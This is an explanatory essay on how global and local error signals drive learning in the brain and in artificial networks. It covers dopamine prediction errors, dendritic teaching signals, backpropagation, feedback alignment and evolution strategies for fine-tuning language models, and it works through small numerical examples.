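# Combining global and local error signals in brains and in deep learning

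## What counts as a global or a local error signal

Brains and artificial neural networks learn mainly by changing the strength of the connections between neurons. An error signal guides those changes according to how far the network's behaviour fell short of some goal. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers both divide error signals into global and local ones. In the brain, the usual example of a global signal is dopamine, a chemical that a small number of cells release over wide areas. A local signal arises inside a single neuron or a small circuit. Most artificial networks learn from one error, which the training program computes at the output and passes back through the layers.

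*The brain as a blueprint* (Guillaume Etter, 2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, suggests that the power of cortical circuits may lie in combining global and local error signals, which "rarely co-exist in current AI models". Etter supports the claim about brains much more fully than the one about AI.

### The circuit behind the claim

A neuron collects signals from other neurons on its dendrites, the branching fibres that lead to its cell body. When enough excitation arrives within a short time, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down its axon to the next neurons. Synapses, the junctions between one neuron's axon and another's dendrites, differ widely in how strongly they pass on a spike. Most neuroscientists regard lasting changes in synaptic strength as the physical basis of learning and memory. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*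 (Tyulmankov, 2024) describes the standard simplification, in which each synapse is a single number, its weight. The neuron's firing rate is then a fixed nonlinear function of the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by its weight.

This leaves out the shape of the cell, on which Etter's argument depends. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have short basal dendrites around the cell body and a long apical dendrite that extends away from it and branches. Sensory input arrives mostly at the basal dendrites (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026, *Local processors*), and feedback about context from other brain areas arrives mostly at the apical dendrite. A calcium spike, a large electrical event in the apical dendrite, can reach the cell body and turn ordinary firing into a burst. Spikes at the cell body also travel back up the dendrite, where they make a calcium spike more likely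 if feedback is arriving at the same time.

Inhibitory cells control whether any of this can happen. Somatostatin cells suppress the apical dendrite. VIP cells (named for vasoactive intestinal peptide, a molecule they contain) mostly suppress the somatostatin cells, so activity in VIP cells releases the apical dendrite from inhibition. Etter points out that attention and reinforcement strongly affect VIP cells, often through acetylcholine and noradrenaline. Like dopamine, these are neuromodulators, chemicals that brain cells release widely and that alter how other neurons respond and learn. In the proposed sequence, a neuromodulator reaches a whole patch of cortex and activates VIP cells, which suppress somatostatin cells, and this allows calcium signals to spread in the apical dendrite and synapses there to change. Every cell in the patch receives the same chemical, but how any particular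 synapse changes depends on the input to its own dendrite.

Etter treats dopamine as a global error signal but doubts that such signals account for most learning. Etter suggests that, together with feedback and local inhibition, they could switch synaptic change on and set its direction.

Experiments support the wiring and the release from inhibition. On the content of the dendritic signal, Etter writes only that the dendritic computations "could represent prediction errors", citing a 2018 computer model by João Sacramento and colleagues that includes no brain recordings. The circuit therefore gives good reason to think that a widely released chemical controls *when* a dendrite's synapses can change, but weaker reason to think that they then learn from an error. Etter also claims that the two kinds of signal are rarely combined in AI, but offers no count of models and no citation, only the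 remark that building such inhibitory circuits into deep networks remains an active area of research. Whether this claim is true depends on what "global" and "local" mean, and defining them requires knowing what the error in an artificial network is.

### Loss, gradient and backpropagation

In machine learning the goal is explicit. A loss function turns the gap between the network's output and the desired output into one number, and training tries to lower that number. A common choice is half the squared difference, L = ½(t − y)², where y is the output and t the target. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight: how fast L rises if that weight rises a little and all the others stay put. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope,

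Δw = −η ∂L/∂w,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

The slopes are hard to find because a weight near the input affects one neuron, which affects many neurons in the next layer, and so on up to the output. Working out how much each connection contributed to a good or bad result, and so how it should change, is called the credit assignment problem. Etter compares it to asking which moves won or lost a game of chess. *Backpropagation and the brain*, by Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, describes the same problem in the cortex, whose synapses are also part of layered networks.

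Backpropagation solves the problem exactly for artificial networks. Other fields already knew the algorithm when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, applied it to neural networks. The derivation is short. Neuron i receives the total input

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼ,

where hⱼ is the output of neuron j in the layer below and wᵢⱼ the weight between them. Its own output is hᵢ = φ(zᵢ), with φ the fixed nonlinear function. The weight wᵢⱼ can affect the loss only by way of zᵢ, and raising it by one unit raises zᵢ by hⱼ. The chain rule of calculus then gives

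∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = δᵢ hⱼ, with δᵢ = ∂L/∂zᵢ.

The quantity δᵢ is the backpropagated error of neuron i: the rate at which the loss would rise if that neuron's total input rose. For an output neuron with no nonlinearity and the loss above, it is simply y − t. A neuron deeper in the network can affect the loss only through the neurons k that it feeds in the next layer, so its error is a sum over theirs:

δᵢ = φ′(zᵢ) Σₖ wₖᵢ δₖ.

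Here φ′ is the slope of φ. One sweep from the output down to the first layer computes δ for every neuron, reusing at each layer the errors from the layer above. These δ values then give the slope for every weight.

Tyulmankov compares this with the oldest rule for learning at a synapse, which Donald Hebb put forward in words in 1949. Under Hebb's rule, the connection between two neurons grows stronger if one repeatedly helps the other to fire. In its simplest mathematical form, the change is Δw = η x h, where x is the activity of the sending neuron and h that of the receiving one. The backpropagation update has the same form, with −δᵢ in place of h. But while everything in Hebb's rule is available at the synapse, δᵢ depends on the errors of all the neurons one layer up and on the weights that lead to them.

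### Three distinctions under two words

Whether the backpropagated error δᵢ counts as global or local depends on the definition. Tyulmankov uses "global" for a single value common to all the synapses in a network, such as a reward, and "local" for a value that can be unique to each neuron or synapse. By that definition δᵢ is local, because every neuron has its own. Nøkland and Eidnes (2019), in *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals*, treat the same error as global because it comes from a "global loss function" at the output; their local errors come from separate losses attached to individual layers. Hu and colleagues also call backpropagation global, and contrast it with a local error, the mismatch within one neuron between the input to its apical dendrite and the input to its basal dendrites.

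The meaning of "global" can shift within a single paper. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) first uses the word for neuromodulators, which act slowly and with little precision in space or time. Later it uses "global error broadcasting" for schemes that send the output error directly to every layer at once. One of these, direct feedback alignment, multiplies the output error by a fixed random matrix on the way, so although the error is broadcast, each neuron receives its own mixture of the error's components. The paper uses "fully local" for a different property of a learning rule, that each synapse has access to every quantity the rule requires.

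Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, go some way towards untangling this. Their classification of learning rules records the source of the objective separately from the scope of the update, that is, whether a rule needs information beyond the synapse. Neither attribute captures the difference between one number for everybody and one number each, which matters most to neuroscientists. It is cleaner to ask of any teaching signal

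- where it originates, in a final objective for the whole system or in the layer or synapse itself;
- how specific it is, from one value for a large population to a different value for every neuron;
- where it is read, meaning where it meets the synapses that it changes and what has to reach them for that to work.

| Signal | Where it originates | How specific it is | Where it is read |
|---|---|---|---|
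| Dopamine | Reward, compared with what the animal expected | One value, or a few, for a large population | At synapses across whole brain regions |
| Dendritic error | In models, usually feedback from other brain areas; in living brains, unsettled | Its own value for each neuron | In a dendrite of the neuron whose synapses change |
| Backpropagated error | The final loss, at the network's output | Its own value for each unit | At each unit, after travelling down through every layer above |
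| Layer-level loss | An objective attached to one layer or block | Its own value for each unit | Only within that layer or block |
| Hebbian learning | Nowhere: the rule has no objective | Its own value for each connection | At the synapse, from the two neurons it joins |

On the standard account, dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus the predicted value of what follows, minus the reward that was expected. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* notes that the axons delivering dopamine spread diffusely, which suits them to carrying reinforcement to many brain areas at once. The same study gives superstitious behaviour as an example of the drawback of diffuse delivery, where an animal repeats a movement that happened to come just before a reward but had nothing to do with it.

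Each column of the table groups the five rows differently. By origin, dopamine and the backpropagated error belong together, since both reflect how well the whole system did. By specificity, dopamine is in a group of its own. The backpropagated error is the most global of the five when judged by whether everything a synapse needs is available inside its own neuron.

Whether Etter's remark about AI is true therefore depends on how global and local signals are defined. If it means that artificial networks seldom combine a final objective with neuron-specific signals, it is false, because backpropagation does that in nearly every deep network in use. It is more plausible if it is about where errors originate, since most networks train on a final loss without layer-level losses. It is also plausible if it means that a single broadcast number is seldom combined with neuron-specific errors, although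 reinforcement learning is a large exception because it multiplies a backpropagated gradient by one reward-based number. This last reading best fits Etter's examples, which are neuromodulators for global signals and dendrites for local ones.

### A two-neuron example

Specificity matters even in a very small network. Suppose one input x = 1 feeds two linear neurons with weights w₁ and w₂, both 0.5 at the start. Their outputs are h₁ = w₁ and h₂ = w₂. The network's output is y = h₁ − h₂, and the target is 1. At the start y = 0, and the loss is ½(1 − 0)² = 0.5.

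Backpropagation begins at the output, where δ = y − t = −1. The two hidden neurons connect to the output with weights +1 and −1, so their errors are δ₁ = −1 and δ₂ = +1. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ rises to 0.6 and w₂ falls to 0.4. The output is now 0.2 and the loss is ½(0.8)² = 0.32. Each further step multiplies the loss by 0.64, so after ten steps it is below 0.006.

If one broadcast message, "the output is too low", replaces the two errors and both neurons respond by raising their weights, both weights go to 0.6. Then y is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the loss is still 0.5. Any equal change to the two weights cancels in the subtraction, so neither a larger step nor lowering both weights would help. The message was accurate but lacked the minus sign between the second neuron and the output, which backpropagation supplies when it multiplies by wₖᵢ.

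Hebb's rule fails here as well. Input and activity are 1 and 0.5 for both neurons, so a step with the same learning rate adds 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to each weight, and the output stays at zero. The rule can also fail when the starting weights differ. If they are 0.4 and 0.6, the output is −0.2 and the loss is 0.72. Hebb's rule adds 0.04 and 0.06, which moves the output to −0.22 and raises the loss to about 0.744. The rule amplifies any existing difference between the weights, whether or not that difference helps. Multiplying both changes by the broadcast error, as a three-factor rule does, makes this step worse, since the error is positive and larger than 1. Such rules can do better when each neuron's activity also varies by chance from one attempt to the next, because the broadcast error can then correlate with that variation.

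Specificity alone is not enough either, as a layer-level loss shows. If the two neurons have their own readout that averages them, g = ½(h₁ + h₂), with a target of 1, then g starts at 0.5 and the layer's loss at 0.125. The gradient of this loss gives each neuron its own error, but the two errors are identical, so a step of 0.1 raises both weights to 0.525. The layer's loss drops to about 0.113, while the final loss stays at 0.5. A readout that subtracted instead of averaging would have produced the right changes. Whether a layer-level loss helps therefore depends on how well its objective matches the final one.

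*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used almost exactly this subtraction in mice. The researchers picked two small groups of pyramidal neurons, four or five cells in each, in the retrosplenial cortex of each mouse. The average activity of one group minus that of the other rotated a striped pattern on a screen, and the mouse was rewarded when the pattern reached a target angle. The groups were intermingled, and the researchers had chosen the sign of each cell's effect, so the predictions of a global and a neuron-specific error signal are easy to separate. If a single broadcast error reached the dendrites, the dendrites of both groups should respond alike whenever the error shrank. If the signal was specific to each neuron, they should respond in opposite ways.

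In all six mice, neurons that pushed the pattern towards the target had large dendritic signals, relative to the activity of the cell body, while the error was falling. Neurons that pushed it away had them while the error was rising. Learning also matched the sign of each cell's contribution, as over days the helpful group kept its activity and the unhelpful group's activity fell. In the two-neuron network, this corresponds to lowering w₂ and leaving w₁ alone. With w₂ at 0.4, the loss falls to 0.405.

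The experiment shows that the dendritic signal is neuron-specific in these cells, but Francioni and colleagues do not know whether it comes from other cortical areas, neuromodulators or computation within the local circuit. If it comes from neuromodulators, the contrast that Etter's claim depends on would be less clear, because the chemical usually treated as the global broadcast would be helping to produce the neuron-specific signal.

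## What a signal broadcast to every neuron can teach

Neuromodulators could have produced the opposite dendritic signals that Francioni and colleagues recorded only if neuromodulator levels differed between neighbouring cells or the cells responded to them differently. Neither fits well with the usual account of dopamine, in which one value is broadcast to a large population. A network can learn from such a signal, which neuroscientists call global, but learning becomes less efficient as the network grows.

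### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

The human brain has only about 400,000 dopamine neurons, most of them in two small nuclei of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) explains their role using Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's model of conditioning. In this model, someone who expects £10 and receives £16 has a prediction error of £6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the next prediction rises by half the error, to £13. Learning stops once the prediction matches the reward.

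That model treats each trial as a single event. The temporal-difference version follows the prediction from moment to moment:

Dₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Here rₜ is the reward received at time t, V(s) is the total future reward predicted from situation s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because of the middle term, an improvement in predicted future reward can produce a positive error before any reward arrives.

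In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues compared this formula with the firing of dopamine neurons in macaque monkeys that received juice. If the juice is worth 1 and we ignore the discount γ, an unpredicted squirt gives D = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the neurons fired more. Once the monkey had learned that a visual cue predicted the juice, the unexpected cue gave D = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the neurons fired more at the cue. When the juice followed, D was 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the neurons did not respond to it. When the experimenter withheld the juice, D was 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the neurons fired less.

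Drug studies suggest that the signal also affects learning. Diederen and Fletcher describe an experiment in which some volunteers took levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and others took haloperidol, which blocks dopamine's action. The levodopa group had larger prediction-error signals in the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that receives much of the brain's dopamine, and won more money in a choice task. Dopamine probably conveys more than reward prediction error, since some of its activity seems to track surprise whether the outcome is good or bad.

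### Three factors and a fading trace

The value D measures how well things went, but it doesn't indicate which synapses were responsible. A three-factor rule gets that information from each synapse's own activity. It multiplies the two activities in Hebb's rule, x and h, by a third, modulating signal such as D.

The three factors do not coincide in time. Two neurons fire together within milliseconds, while the reward may come seconds later. Models bridge the gap with an eligibility trace, a fading record at the synapse that, as Liu, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Biologically-plausible backpropagation through arbitrary timespans via local neuromodulators*, put it, preserves the memory of joint activity. With e for the trace and λ for the fraction of it that survives each time step, the rule is

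eₜ = λeₜ₋₁ + xₜhₜ,  Δwₜ = ηDₜeₜ.

It works in three steps:

1. When the two neurons are active together, the trace at their synapse rises.
2. The trace then decays, by the same fraction in each time step.
3. When the broadcast signal arrives, the weight changes in proportion to whatever is left of the trace.

Suppose the trace halves every second, and three synapses receive the same dopamine signal, D = 1, with η = 0.1. The first, whose neurons were active together one second earlier with xh = 1, has a trace of 0.5, so its weight increases by 0.05. The second, whose neurons were active together three seconds earlier with xh = 1, has a trace of 0.125, so its weight increases by 0.0125. The third was silent, so its weight does not change.

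Wärnberg and Kumar (2023), in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, cite experiments in which synapses from cortex to striatum depend on these three factors, and suggest that the calcium concentration at the synapse could serve as the trace. The trace records only that a synapse was active, so an animal can acquire a superstitious movement. To learn whether a neuron's activity helped, the brain or the training program has to vary that activity and see how the result changes.

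### Reinforcing the noise

Broadcasting "too low" failed in the two-neuron network because both neurons responded in the same way. If each neuron's activity instead varies by chance, h₁ might rise by 0.1 and h₂ fall by 0.05 from the same start. The output then becomes 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15, and the loss falls from 0.5 to ½(0.85)² ≈ 0.361. Both neurons receive only one number, the drop of about 0.139.

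Each neuron now multiplies the number by its own noise ξᵢ:

Δwᵢ = (η/σ²)(L₀ − L)ξᵢx,

where L₀ is the loss without noise, L the loss with it and σ the typical size of the noise. Since the loss fell, each neuron moves in the direction of its noise, so w₁ rises and w₂ falls, as they should. With σ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the new weights are about 0.639 and 0.431, and the loss without noise drops to 0.314. A backpropagation step with the same learning rate reached 0.32, so this draw of noise was lucky.

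Other draws are less helpful. If the noise is +0.1 and +0.05, it lowers the loss only to 0.451, and the rule raises both weights, although w₂ should fall. The update still lowers the loss, to 0.476, because the helpful change in w₁ outweighs the harmful one in w₂. To a first approximation, the noise ξ changes the loss by Σδᵢξᵢ, where δᵢ is the backpropagated error of neuron i. The rule then moves the neurons by an amount proportional to −(Σδᵢξᵢ)ξ, and this changes the loss in proportion to −(Σδᵢξᵢ)², which is never positive. A small enough step therefore lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever the noise was. If the noise raises the loss, the broadcast number is negative and each neuron moves against its noise.

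This is a three-factor rule in which the postsynaptic factor is how far the neuron's activity departs from its usual level, not the activity itself. The broadcast number, like the reward prediction error, measures the result relative to what would have happened anyway.

### What a single number costs

The price of this scheme is noise in the estimate, and it can be worked out exactly for small Gaussian noise. Give each of N neurons independent noise ξᵢ = σzᵢ, where zᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1. The loss changes by about σΣⱼδⱼzⱼ. Multiplying the change by a neuron's noise and dividing by σ² gives that neuron's estimate of its own error:

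δ̂ᵢ = zᵢ Σⱼ δⱼzⱼ.

The product zᵢzⱼ averages 0 for two different neurons and 1 for the same neuron, so all terms but one average to 0 and the mean of the estimate δ̂ᵢ is δᵢ.

For its spread, take the squared length of the whole estimate, (Σδⱼzⱼ)²Σzᵢ². Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the axes can be turned until the true gradient lies along the first one. With |δ|² for its squared length, the expression becomes

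|δ|² z₁²(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_N²).

The average of z₁⁴ is 3, and the average of each of the other N − 1 products is 1. The total is therefore (N + 2)|δ|², and subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves a variance of

(N + 1)|δ|².

Only 2|δ|² of this lies along the true gradient. The remaining (N − 1)|δ|² is movement in directions that don't change the loss to first order.

With two neurons, the variance is three times the squared signal, which is tolerable. With a thousand, it is 1,001 times the squared signal, and it takes about a thousand noisy tries to average the noise down to the size of the signal. Backpropagation needs only one forward and one backward pass. Adding noise to the weights instead of the neurons is worse still, because N becomes the number of weights, which is a million for a layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each.

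Justin Werfel, Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung found the same scaling in 2005 by analysing how fast a single-layer linear network learns. With each method at its best learning rate, learning by adding noise to the neurons was slower than following the gradient by a factor equal to the number of output neurons. Adding noise to the weights instead was slower still, by a further factor equal to the number of inputs.

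The calculation also shows an advantage of broadcasting a *prediction error* instead of the raw result. If the neurons received −L instead of L₀ − L, the estimate would still be right on average because the noise averages to zero, but its variance would increase by about N(L₀/σ)². In the two-neuron example, the increase is 50, while the rule that subtracts the expected loss has a total variance of 6.

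### Thirty tries for billions of weights

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained large language models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights with one score per try, although by this arithmetic that should be hopeless. At each step, their method, evolution strategies, makes 30 copies of an already trained model, adds different Gaussian noise to all the weights of each copy, and gives each copy one score for its answers. It subtracts the average from each score and divides by the spread, then multiplies each copy's noise by the result and adds the sum to the model's weights. This is the two-neuron rule with noise on the weights and 30 tries per step.

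Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average. PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that use backpropagation, gained 17.9 and about 21 points from the same number of evaluations, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO for each model and used one fixed setting for evolution strategies. Earlier work with evolution strategies had used 10,000 or more copies for models with only millions of weights.

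Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found a closer result in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, which compared evolution strategies with GRPO on a 4-billion-weight model and four tasks. After 100 steps, evolution strategies trailed by nearly 7 points on the chemistry task, but after 300 steps they led on all four tasks by 1.5 to about 5 points.

The variance is still there. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculated that with d weights and P copies, the useless part of each step is √((d − 1)/P) times as long as the useful part. For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, that is about 15,000. Their explanation for why training works anyway is that length alone does no harm. In their model the expected gain from a step of size α has the form

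αS − (α²/2P) tr(Q),

where S depends on the gradient and the scale of the noise but not on the number of copies. The matrix Q describes how the reward curves downwards around the current weights, and tr(Q) is the sum of that curvature over all directions. More copies shrink only the penalty. If the reward curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest, the sum stays small even with billions of weights, and 30 copies are enough. Hoy and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Liang and colleagues that found such low-dimensional curvature in fine-tuning, and Dailey and colleagues' own measurements agree: the gain per step on a small Sudoku task levelled off at around 30 copies.

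They also found that for most of training, all 30 copies scored worse than the unperturbed model, yet the model kept improving. In billions of dimensions, all random steps have almost the same length, so moving away from the current weights lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared drop and leaves the differences between copies, which still point in a useful direction. The average score plays the same role as the expected reward in a reward prediction error.

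Another explanation, from Gan and Isola's *Neural Thickets* (2026), is that many weight settings close to those of a large pretrained model do better at a given task, so random search finds them easily. They drew random perturbations of the weights, kept the best few and took a majority vote among them. This method was competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. A replication in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) had more mixed results. It tried 300 perturbations on grade-school mathematics problems and found improved versions of 12 of 18 models. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues added a random bias to the model's output scores instead of changing its weights, and did as well or better on most reasoning tasks. They attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting. Their result leaves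 little support for the idea that better nearby weights explain the results. That idea also cannot explain the later stages of Dailey and colleagues' runs, when none of the nearby weights was better, but it may matter at the start, when many were.

The number of copies needed also depends on details the variance formula leaves out. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, made two copies work by not normalising the scores. With two copies, normalisation turns any difference into +1 and −1, so a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of fifty. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a model with 0.5 billion weights got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies and needed 32, whereas for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, 16 copies did nearly as well as 64. The larger models needed no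 more copies than the smallest one, so the number of weights does not by itself determine how many are needed.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues instead that the direct method is ineffective and unstable, because random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular to any useful one. The geometry is correct and restates the factor of 15,000, but the conclusion is too strong, given how many models the method has improved.

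The wandering does have a drawback. Hoy and colleagues measured weight changes 87 to 107 times larger than GRPO's, and their size closely matched the prediction for a random walk. After the four tasks in turn, the model trained with evolution strategies had dropped from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the one trained with GRPO had risen to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, however, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

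Most of these results start from a pretrained model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) did pretrain a language model with the method, but needed large populations. Dailey and colleagues trained a network of 60,000 weights from scratch with 16 copies, on the much easier task of recognising handwritten digits. Unlike an animal, a computer can give every copy the same 800 problems and regenerate each copy's noise exactly from a stored seed. These experiments show that one number per try can train a very large system, but they are weaker evidence that dopamine alone could train a cortex.

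### Several numbers instead of one

A mouse learning to reach for food could receive one number, the final distance between its paw and the pellet, or three, one for the error along each dimension of space. Three would be more useful, and some evidence suggests that dopamine carries more than one number.

In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained 40 mice to turn a wheel towards a striped pattern that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Some mice adopted a one-sided strategy, turning right when they saw the pattern on the right and left otherwise, or the reverse. In these mice, dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum responded to the pattern on the side they relied on and hardly at all to the pattern on the other side, even when they were equally accurate on both. The dopamine signal matched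 a partial error, computed only from the visual stimuli. A reward prediction error computed from everything the mouse relied on would have responded to both patterns.

The researchers then stimulated dopamine fibres in five one-sided mice after wrong choices. Accuracy fell only on trials with the pattern the mouse used, whereas extra water after wrong choices shifted behaviour on all trials. Their model needed three errors to reproduce both effects: one based on the total prediction, one on the visual stimuli alone and one on everything that stays constant from trial to trial. A version with a single error matched the mice's learning curves just as well, so the evidence for three errors comes from the stimulation experiment.

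Other chemicals may add further channels. Many cortical neurons release small signalling molecules called neuropeptides, and different cell types make and respond to different ones. Liu and colleagues simulated a recurrent network, one whose neurons feed back on each other, in which such molecules carried information to neurons about their indirect effects on the error. They tested it on producing a wave-shaped output and on judging whether two cues separated by a delay matched. On both tasks, the network learned almost as well with two modulatory cell types, excitatory and inhibitory, as with a separate feedback weight for every connection, and it beat a plain three-factor rule. On a third task, recognising digits presented one pixel at a time, the rule did much worse than backpropagation even with connection-specific weights, and Liu and colleagues did not test the two-type version. The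 two channels also supplemented a learning signal from the output that already differed from neuron to neuron.

It is less obvious that dopamine itself could deliver several errors, because its release is so diffuse. The axon of a single dopamine neuron can cover up to 5% of the striatum. Wärnberg and Kumar simulated a striatum that had to produce a four-dimensional movement lasting 200 milliseconds. They assumed that each of four dopamine neurons carried the error in one dimension. Each neuron released dopamine at ten random points in a cube of tissue, and the dopamine thinned out as it spread, so every striatal cell received its own mixture of the four errors. The network learned better than one in which only the output connections changed. This benefit vanished when all the cells received the same dopamine, or when dopamine spread so far that the mixtures became identical.

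An arbitrary mixture can help because of feedback alignment, in which the output weights adapt to the feedback that the neurons happen to receive. Suppose the output error reaches the neurons of the two-neuron network through fixed weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The second weight has the wrong sign, because that neuron's output weight is −1. If the output weights stay fixed at +1 and −1, each step raises the loss, which reaches about 1.10 after ten steps. If the output weights also learn, each in proportion to its neuron's activity, the loss after ten steps is 0.068, compared with 0.179 when only the output weights are trained. The feedback keeps increasing the second neuron's activity, and the larger that activity, the faster its output weight rises. After ten steps this weight has moved from −1 to −0.43, closer to the positive values for which the feedback would have the right sign.

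Wärnberg and Kumar's simulation depended on the same process. When they froze the output connections, learning in the striatum stopped helping. When dopamine lingered longer than the movement's timescale of about 20 milliseconds, the network did worse than with no striatal learning, although faster dynamics at the synapse could compensate. Wärnberg and Kumar assume that dopamine neurons have access to the four errors. Their simulation shows that such a signal can survive diffuse release, but not whether the brain computes one.

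Direct feedback alignment, which Arild Nøkland proposed in 2016, applies the idea to deep networks. The error for layer l is

δₗ = Bₗε ⊙ φ′(zₗ),

where ε is the output error, with one component per output, Bₗ is the layer's fixed random matrix and ⊙ multiplies element by element. For a network that sorts images into ten categories, the broadcast has ten values. It trains fully connected networks reasonably well but struggles with convolutional ones, which reuse the same small filters across an image.

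In 2021, David Clark, L. F. Abbott and SueYeon Chung removed even the random matrix and sent the same ten-component error vector to every unit. They gave each unit a vector of activities, with one component per output, and kept all weights after the first layer from going negative. This constraint rules out minus signs like the one that made the uniform broadcast fail in the two-neuron example, so the updates always have the same sign as the true gradient. On two standard image tests, handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, their rule matched backpropagation in networks of this kind, including convolutional ones.

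Hanut and Kadmon (2025), in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, tested how few error values ordinary networks need as feedback. They split each feedback matrix into two, B = QP, where P compresses the error to r numbers and Q distributes these to the neurons. When P and Q were random and fixed, learning could settle on a wrong solution if r was smaller than the number of outputs. When both learned through local rules, with P picking out the directions in which the error varied most, the network matched backpropagation once r equalled the number of categories. This held at r = 10 on CIFAR-10, for fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks, and at r = 50, 75 and 100 on versions of a harder image test with 50, 75 and 100 categories. The layers were far wider, with 512 neurons each in the fully connected network. In the convolutional network, accuracy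 dropped noticeably once the narrowest layer received only eight values.

The number of broadcast values needed thus seems to depend on the task, not on the size of the network. This greatly reduces the broadcast for image classification but may not reduce it for language models, whose output has one component for each of the many thousands of tokens in their vocabulary. The reduction also applies only to the broadcast. In Hanut and Kadmon's rule, each neuron weights the ten values by its own learned row of Q, so its error is neuron-specific, and a biological version would need synapses where each neuron could store those weights.

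## How a dendrite can carry an error meant for one neuron

The apical dendrite of a pyramidal neuron is an obvious place for synapses that deliver an error meant for that neuron. Each pyramidal neuron has its own apical dendrite, which receives feedback from other brain areas and is long enough to hold a different voltage from the cell body. In several models, this dendrite carries an error that the neuron's other synapses learn from. Neuroscientists would call this error local because its value differs from neuron to neuron, but in most of these models it originates at the network's final output.

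### Two input zones in one cell

The largest pyramidal neurons have their cell bodies in layer 5 of the cortex's six. Each neuron's apical dendrite extends to layer 1, just under the brain's surface, and ends in thin branches called the tuft. Axons from higher cortical areas and from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, make synapses on the tuft, far from the sensory input near the cell body.

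A small voltage change in the tuft mostly fades before it reaches the cell body. Calcium channels in the dendrite can make up for this loss. They open when the voltage rises far enough, and the calcium that flows in raises the voltage further. The resulting calcium spikes turn single spikes into bursts, so feedback affects whether the neuron fires bursts or single spikes more than whether it fires at all.

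Calcium also matters for learning. *Burst control*, a simulation study of layer 5 neurons, uses a plasticity model for the tuft in which a low calcium concentration leaves a synapse unchanged, a higher one weakens it, and a still higher one strengthens it. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (Scheib, Newman and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in sensory cortex suggesting that calcium spikes in the tuft can quickly and lastingly change what a layer 5 neuron responds to. So feedback has a route to a neuron's synapses, but whether it could carry an error to them is a harder question, and most of the work on it has been theoretical.

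### Learning to predict the cell body

Urbanczik and Senn (2014), in *Learning by the Dendritic Prediction of Somatic Spiking*, reduced the neuron to a cell body and one dendrite. The dendrite receives ordinary input through synapses that can change. The cell body receives a teaching input through synapses that cannot. Its voltage U follows

dU/dt = −g_L U + g_D(V − U) + g_E(E_E − U) + g_I(E_I − U),

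where V is the dendrite's voltage and both voltages are relative to rest. The first term is leakage through the membrane, and the second couples the cell body to the dendrite. The last two are the teaching input: excitation of strength g_E pulls U towards E_E, and inhibition of strength g_I pulls it towards E_I. The two cancel at a target voltage between them,

U_M = (g_E E_E + g_I E_I)/(g_E + g_I).

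Without teaching input, the cell body would settle at V* = g_D V/(g_L + g_D), a slightly weakened copy of the dendrite's voltage. Urbanczik and Senn call the firing rate that would follow, φ(V*), the dendrite's prediction. Apart from a positive weighting factor, the average change at a synapse with presynaptic activity x is

Δw = η [φ(U) − φ(V*)] x.

The synapse can get both rates from inside its own neuron. The dendrite's voltage gives φ(V*), and the spikes that travel back from the cell body give an estimate of φ(U).

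Suppose g_L = 0.2, g_D = 0.8 and V = 10 millivolts, so that the dendrite's prediction, V*, is 8 millivolts. A teaching input with a total strength of 0.25 and a target of 18 millivolts moves the cell body to (0.8 × 10 + 0.25 × 18)/1.25 = 10 millivolts. This is 2 millivolts above V*, so the active synapses strengthen. When V* reaches 10, the cell body is at 11.6. The gap between the cell body and V* is always a fifth of the distance from V* to the target, so the synapses keep strengthening until V* reaches 18. After that, removing the teaching input changes nothing.

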